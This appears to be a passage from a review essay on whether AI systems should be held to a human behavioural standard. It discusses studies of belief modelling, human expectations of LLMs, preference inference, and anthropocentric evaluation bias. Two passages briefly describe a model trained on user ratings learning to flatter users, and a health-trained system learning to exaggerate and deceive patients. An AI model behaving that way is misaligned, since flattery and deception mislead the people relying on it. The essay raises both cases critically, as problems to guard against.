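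Suppose we watch Alice on three maps. On the first, anyone can reach the bakery, and she goes there. On the other two, the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. Her choices make sense only if she prefers the bakery but doesn't know about the route through the building. If she preferred the restaurant, she would have gone there all three times, and if she preferred the bakery and knew about the route, she would have gone to the bakery every time. A program that models only her preferences would wrongly infer that she prefers the restaurant, because she went there twice and to the bakery once.

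The researchers tested this with mazes in which some blocks had passages that were easy to overlook. The program that modelled only preferences was confidently wrong in the case like Alice's, while the one that also modelled the person's view was right. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70 got this case right, and 98 or 99 got each of the other three right. The researchers had told the program which feature someone might overlook. A real street has too many such features to list, and Rane and colleagues accept that their simple method wouldn't handle them.

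The experiment is good evidence that an AI system needs to model how people see a situation, but not that it should adopt their view. The successful program treated the passages as open and allowed for the chance that a person might miss them. A program that treated them as walls could also have worked out Alice's preference, but it couldn't have told her about the short cut. The argument from concepts therefore supports assistant C in the coat example, not assistant B.

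### Expecting a machine to have a person's strengths

Another argument for the human standard comes from how people decide when to rely on AI systems. They see a system do a few things and guess what else it can do, much as they would with a new colleague. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this the human generalization function. It describes how seeing a model answer one question affects a person's belief that it will answer another correctly.

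They illustrate why this matters with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the first model fail at calculus will use it only for arithmetic, where it is always right. A user who sees the second do multivariable calculus may trust it with everything. If that user asks equal numbers of questions about all three subjects, a third of the answers will be wrong, so the more capable model gives its user worse results.

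To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about pairs of questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and then could revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, it was more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

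The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict these judgements, and compared its predictions with the real answers of eight models. If b is a person's estimated confidence that the model will be right, the score for each question is

b if the model is right, or α(1 − b) if it is wrong

and the average is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The number α sets how much mistakes matter. A value of 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and 99 suits a user who wants to be 99 percent sure. GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight for the first kind of user (0.57) and the lowest for the second (0.379).

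The reversal attracted attention because it suggested that better models could be more dangerous when used carefully. But the highest score for the second kind of user, from the small model Alpaca, was only 0.392. Both results came from 500 sampled pairs, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. At this setting the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and it implies that people were on average a little over 60 percent confident in those answers for both models. The better-supported finding is that people's guesses gave little warning of mistakes, whichever model made them.

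Ashesh Rambachan, one of the researchers, said in MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* that the models "don't actually show patterns of expertise like people would". This can still be true of recent models. Inkling 2 Small solved most of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but failed at nearly all of the games in ARC-AGI-3, although the test conditions may be partly to blame. Someone who had watched it solve the puzzles would hardly expect it to fail at so many of the games.

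Researchers can make the same mistake as other users. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model responds as people do in one experiment, researchers may expect it to behave like people in related experiments.

The best reply is that people can learn what machines are like. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) studied people playing a number-guessing game against language models. As the title indicates, they expected the models to be rational and cooperative, not simply to play like other people. This expectation seems fairly accurate. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), language models cooperate more than people in versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and their choices in guessing games are closer to the game-theory solution.

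People ask an assistant a much wider range of questions than a game like this covers, so the assistant's strengths and weaknesses may be harder to learn. Vafa and colleagues suggest interfaces that show users where a model performs well. If these work, a system needs to be predictable rather than human-like, which is easier to achieve. A calculator, for example, is nothing like a person, but people know what to use it for.

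### Copying people's faults

The main argument against the human standard is that people often make mistakes and treat each other badly. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) applies this argument to values as well as behaviour. It cites UNICEF's estimate that about 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. In many places, a model that reproduced common attitudes to child-rearing would endorse hitting children. Choosing a different reference group changes which faults the model copies, but every group has faults.

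They also argue that although people say they want accurate and honest answers from AI, they tend to rate an answer higher when it agrees with them. Developers who train a model on such ratings can end up with a model that flatters users. In the coat example, shoppers who had added the discounts might well prefer an assistant that congratulated them on their choice.

Kazeev and Phan propose instead that AI systems be trained to solve the user's actual problem within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Within these limits, a model should adapt to its users. It can follow local customs and present several views on questions such as economic growth against conservation. The popularity of a practice does not justify breaking the limits. A model may write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial, even if doing so is normal in the trade.

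An obvious objection is that the floor is itself a set of values from one culture. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part can be judged by something other than opinion. Accuracy depends on the facts, a plan's success on its results, honesty on whether the model's own probabilities support its statements, and the rule of law on whether officials apply rules predictably.

This works well for accuracy but less well for the rule of law, because officials can apply an unjust law with perfect consistency. Results aren't always enough to judge by either. An education plan might raise earnings but reduce independence, and someone has to decide which matters more. Kazeev and Phan either base that choice on the user's goals or treat it as a legitimate disagreement.

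They also justify the floor as what people, on reflection, want from AI. The argument is therefore against using human behaviour as the standard, but it still relies on human aspirations. It also gives no reason to avoid teaching models about human faults, since a model that had never learned how bribery works couldn't recognise a request to help with it.

### What choices reveal about values

If people's behaviour is a poor standard, perhaps a system could work out what they really want from their choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain why this is difficult. Many AI methods assume that people usually choose what they prefer, with some random error:

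P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

Here U(c) is how much the person values option c, and β is how reliably the person chooses the better option. When β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the option with the highest value.

A serious problem with this formula is that different preferences can produce the same choices. In the coat example, a shopper who chooses the first shop 60 percent of the time could have β = 1 and value the first shop 0.41 more than the second, or have β = −1, value the *second* shop 0.41 more and tend to choose against their own wishes. Because both descriptions predict the same choices, observing more of them won't show which is right. To work out what the shopper values, a program needs some assumption about how people go wrong.

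Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. Adding two discounts, for example, is quick and gives roughly the right answer. On this assumption, the shopper who chose the first shop was saving effort and still wanted the cheaper coat. The program should also give more weight to choices that people have thought about for longer.

Even perfect knowledge of someone's preferences would leave out the reasons behind them, because a preference is only a ranking of one option above another. People build their preferences from richer ideas, such as health, honesty or beauty, and may not be able to rank every option. For example, someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure country without political freedom might be unable to rank one above the other or judge them exactly equal. A formula that gives each option a single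 number can't represent this, because the two numbers must be either different or equal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should help negotiate these standards. Kazeev and Phan object that people with harmful values could approve those values through negotiation. But without negotiation, somebody has to impose the standards, and it is unclear who has the right to do so.

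Both proposals avoid going directly from what people do to what an AI system ought to do, a step philosophers often call the naturalistic fallacy. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim and Donaldson (2018) criticise "mimetic" alignment, in which a system imitates people's values, on these grounds. They prefer "anchored" alignment, which ties the system to ideas about what is valuable in itself. People's choices and answers can still serve as evidence in such a system, and are often the only way to discover that a proposed standard would make someone's life worse.

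### Outcomes and mechanisms

For some tasks, resembling people may be a disadvantage even when people aren't doing anything wrong. In *Beneficial Misalignment*, published on the website of Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, Brian Cheung (2026) accepts that similarity to people is a useful sign of progress while a machine performs worse than they do. For example, a robot that walks like a person is probably walking well. But he argues that once a machine matches people, forcing it to process information as they do would limit it to what they can achieve. This fits the finding that as networks overtook people at recognising distorted pictures, their errors stopped becoming more human-like.

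Cheung's main example comes from 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a person would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. The move baffled experts but helped AlphaGo win. Cheung concludes that we should judge AI systems by their outcomes and not by whether they work as people do. An exception is research on the brain, where the purpose is similarity to people.

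The example is persuasive partly because it comes from Go, where the rules determine who has won. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) points out that many human choices have no objective score, and that a decision that looks poor now may later prove wise. Surprising behaviour is also more harmful outside a game. Rane and colleagues agree that unhuman moves can be valuable for discovery, but not when a self-driving car makes mistakes that no human driver would. Other drivers have to anticipate what the car will do.

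Kazeev and Phan identify another problem with judging only by outcomes. Patients who are overconfident in a treatment may be more likely to stick to it, so a system trained only to improve patients' health could learn to exaggerate. It would then be deceiving patients, even if its results were excellent. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a limit that good results can't override. Cheung's argument against requiring AI systems to have brain-like mechanisms remains strong, but how a system treats people also matters.

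### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

All these arguments assume that researchers can tell what a model's answers mean, but they can't always do that with tests designed for people. Psychologists check a questionnaire by showing that its scores predict something else, for instance that people who describe themselves as impulsive make more impulsive choices. A link found in people may not hold for a language model. The models in the study of everyday dilemmas rated themselves as unimpulsive but often gave impulsive advice, so for them the questionnaire measured only how they describe themselves.

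Famous tests have another problem, because a model may have seen the questions and typical answers during training. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that we should expect a model trained on human-like answers to give similar answers to similar wording, not to situations with a similar meaning. A small change in wording can reverse a question's meaning, and the paper reports that models' answers followed the wording more closely than people's did.

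This risk is real, but it doesn't always occur. Centaur still predicted people's choices well when researchers changed the cover story of an experiment. Dillion and colleagues re-examined a test with reworded moral scenarios and found that confusing wording explained much of the apparent failure.

Researchers could design new tests for AI systems from scratch, but they would then lose the comparison with people. They could instead recheck each human test on models by seeing whether the scores predict what the models do elsewhere. This check matters more for some tests than others. A personality questionnaire is useful only if the answers indicate how a model behaves outside the questionnaire, whereas a discount problem directly measures whether a model can work out a discount, and how it does so matters less.

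### The same choices from a different process

A model can also respond to a change in its situation as people do, but for a different reason. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested this with choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. According to a theory from economics, people choose differently in different settings because the setting changes what they pay attention to. They value each product as

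value = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price)

Jam seems like a treat in a farm shop, where quality gets more weight, and like a staple in a convenience store, where price does.

Suppose the fancy jam costs $3 more and is 2 points better in quality. If both weights are 1, its extra value is 2 − 3 = −1, so the shopper buys the standard jam. If being in a farm shop raises the weight on quality to 2, the extra value is 4 − 3 = 1, and the shopper buys the fancy jam. But a model could also switch by adding 2 points to anything fancy in a farm shop, which gives −1 + 2 = 1. To tell the two processes apart, researchers can improve the fancy jam by another point. Its extra value rises by 2 if the weight has changed, but by 1 if the model adds a fixed bonus.

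All 12 models that Sun and colleagues tested, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were more likely to choose the expensive product when the description suggested a treat, on average more than twice as likely. The researchers then varied prices and quality for the ten models whose probabilities they could read, using five types of description. The models gave more weight to quality and less to price, as the theory predicts for people, in only 26 percent of the 50 combinations of model and description type, compared with the 25 percent expected if each weight had moved up or down at random.

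Every model tended to choose lower prices and better quality, whichever description it received, so the choices weren't random. But the effect of the descriptions on the two weights varied widely between models and between types of description. A researcher who looked only at which product the models bought would have missed this variation and concluded that the models were using the human process. The experiment didn't include people, however, so the difference between the models and people depends on the theory being right about people.

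Whether the difference matters depends on how the model is used. It could mislead a company that uses models instead of customers to decide how much it can charge in a farm shop. It matters less to someone who only wants a sensible jam recommendation.

### Bias towards human methods

A different process can also lead researchers to underestimate a model. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways this happens. The first is to treat every failure as a missing ability, when something about the test may have caused it. In one comparison, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with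 deeper nesting.

Too little time to compute can also hide an ability. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing before answering. It had to complete a sentence about someone putting glow sticks into jars, who needed larger jars because something was too big, by naming what was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

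The second bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss an ability because the model doesn't use the human method. A method should be judged by whether it works on new cases. A program that has memorised a large table of sums can't really add, because it fails on any sum outside the table, but one with a general method can, even if no person would add that way. The unintended rules in the grid puzzles were a problem when they failed on a new grid, not because people wouldn't have thought of them.

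One argument for using human behaviour as the standard is that human thinking is the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and that models learned from text people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point for deciding what to look for, but not as a requirement, because experiments must determine whether a model has an ability by some other route.

Some researchers emphasise models' failures because they want to counter people's tendency to see human qualities in machines too readily. Millière and Rathkopf, following the philosopher Cameron Buckner, reply that fighting one bias with another doesn't make anyone impartial. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that people have predictable biases too. These biases show that people sometimes reason by association, but nobody concludes that people can't reason any other way.

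The same habit can influence how developers build models. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) question the assumption that human-like methods work best in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*. Most language models split text into words or parts of words, which seems natural to people, but models that process raw bytes can handle spelling mistakes better. Models may also reason better with internal numbers than with written sentences. Ibrahim and Cheng add that some users like chatbots because chatbots differ from people, for example in not judging the user.

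Giving up human-like methods can make a model's reasoning harder to check, though. People can look for mistakes in reasoning written in sentences, even if it doesn't fully reflect how the model reached its answer, but not in reasoning that consists of lists of numbers.

Millière and Rathkopf's warning also applies to assistant A, which calculates discounts correctly but doesn't predict that shoppers will get them wrong. GPT-4o's predictions about gambles seemed to show a similar gap. But when Liu and colleagues asked it to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions became less rational and closer to what *people* had chosen. Part of its failure may therefore have come from its assumptions about people rather than an inability to predict irrational choices. The less rational predictions could also be closer to people's choices without capturing why people make mistakes. A more direct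 test would be to ask the model which mistake a hurried shopper is likely to make and compare its answer with the mistakes real shoppers make.
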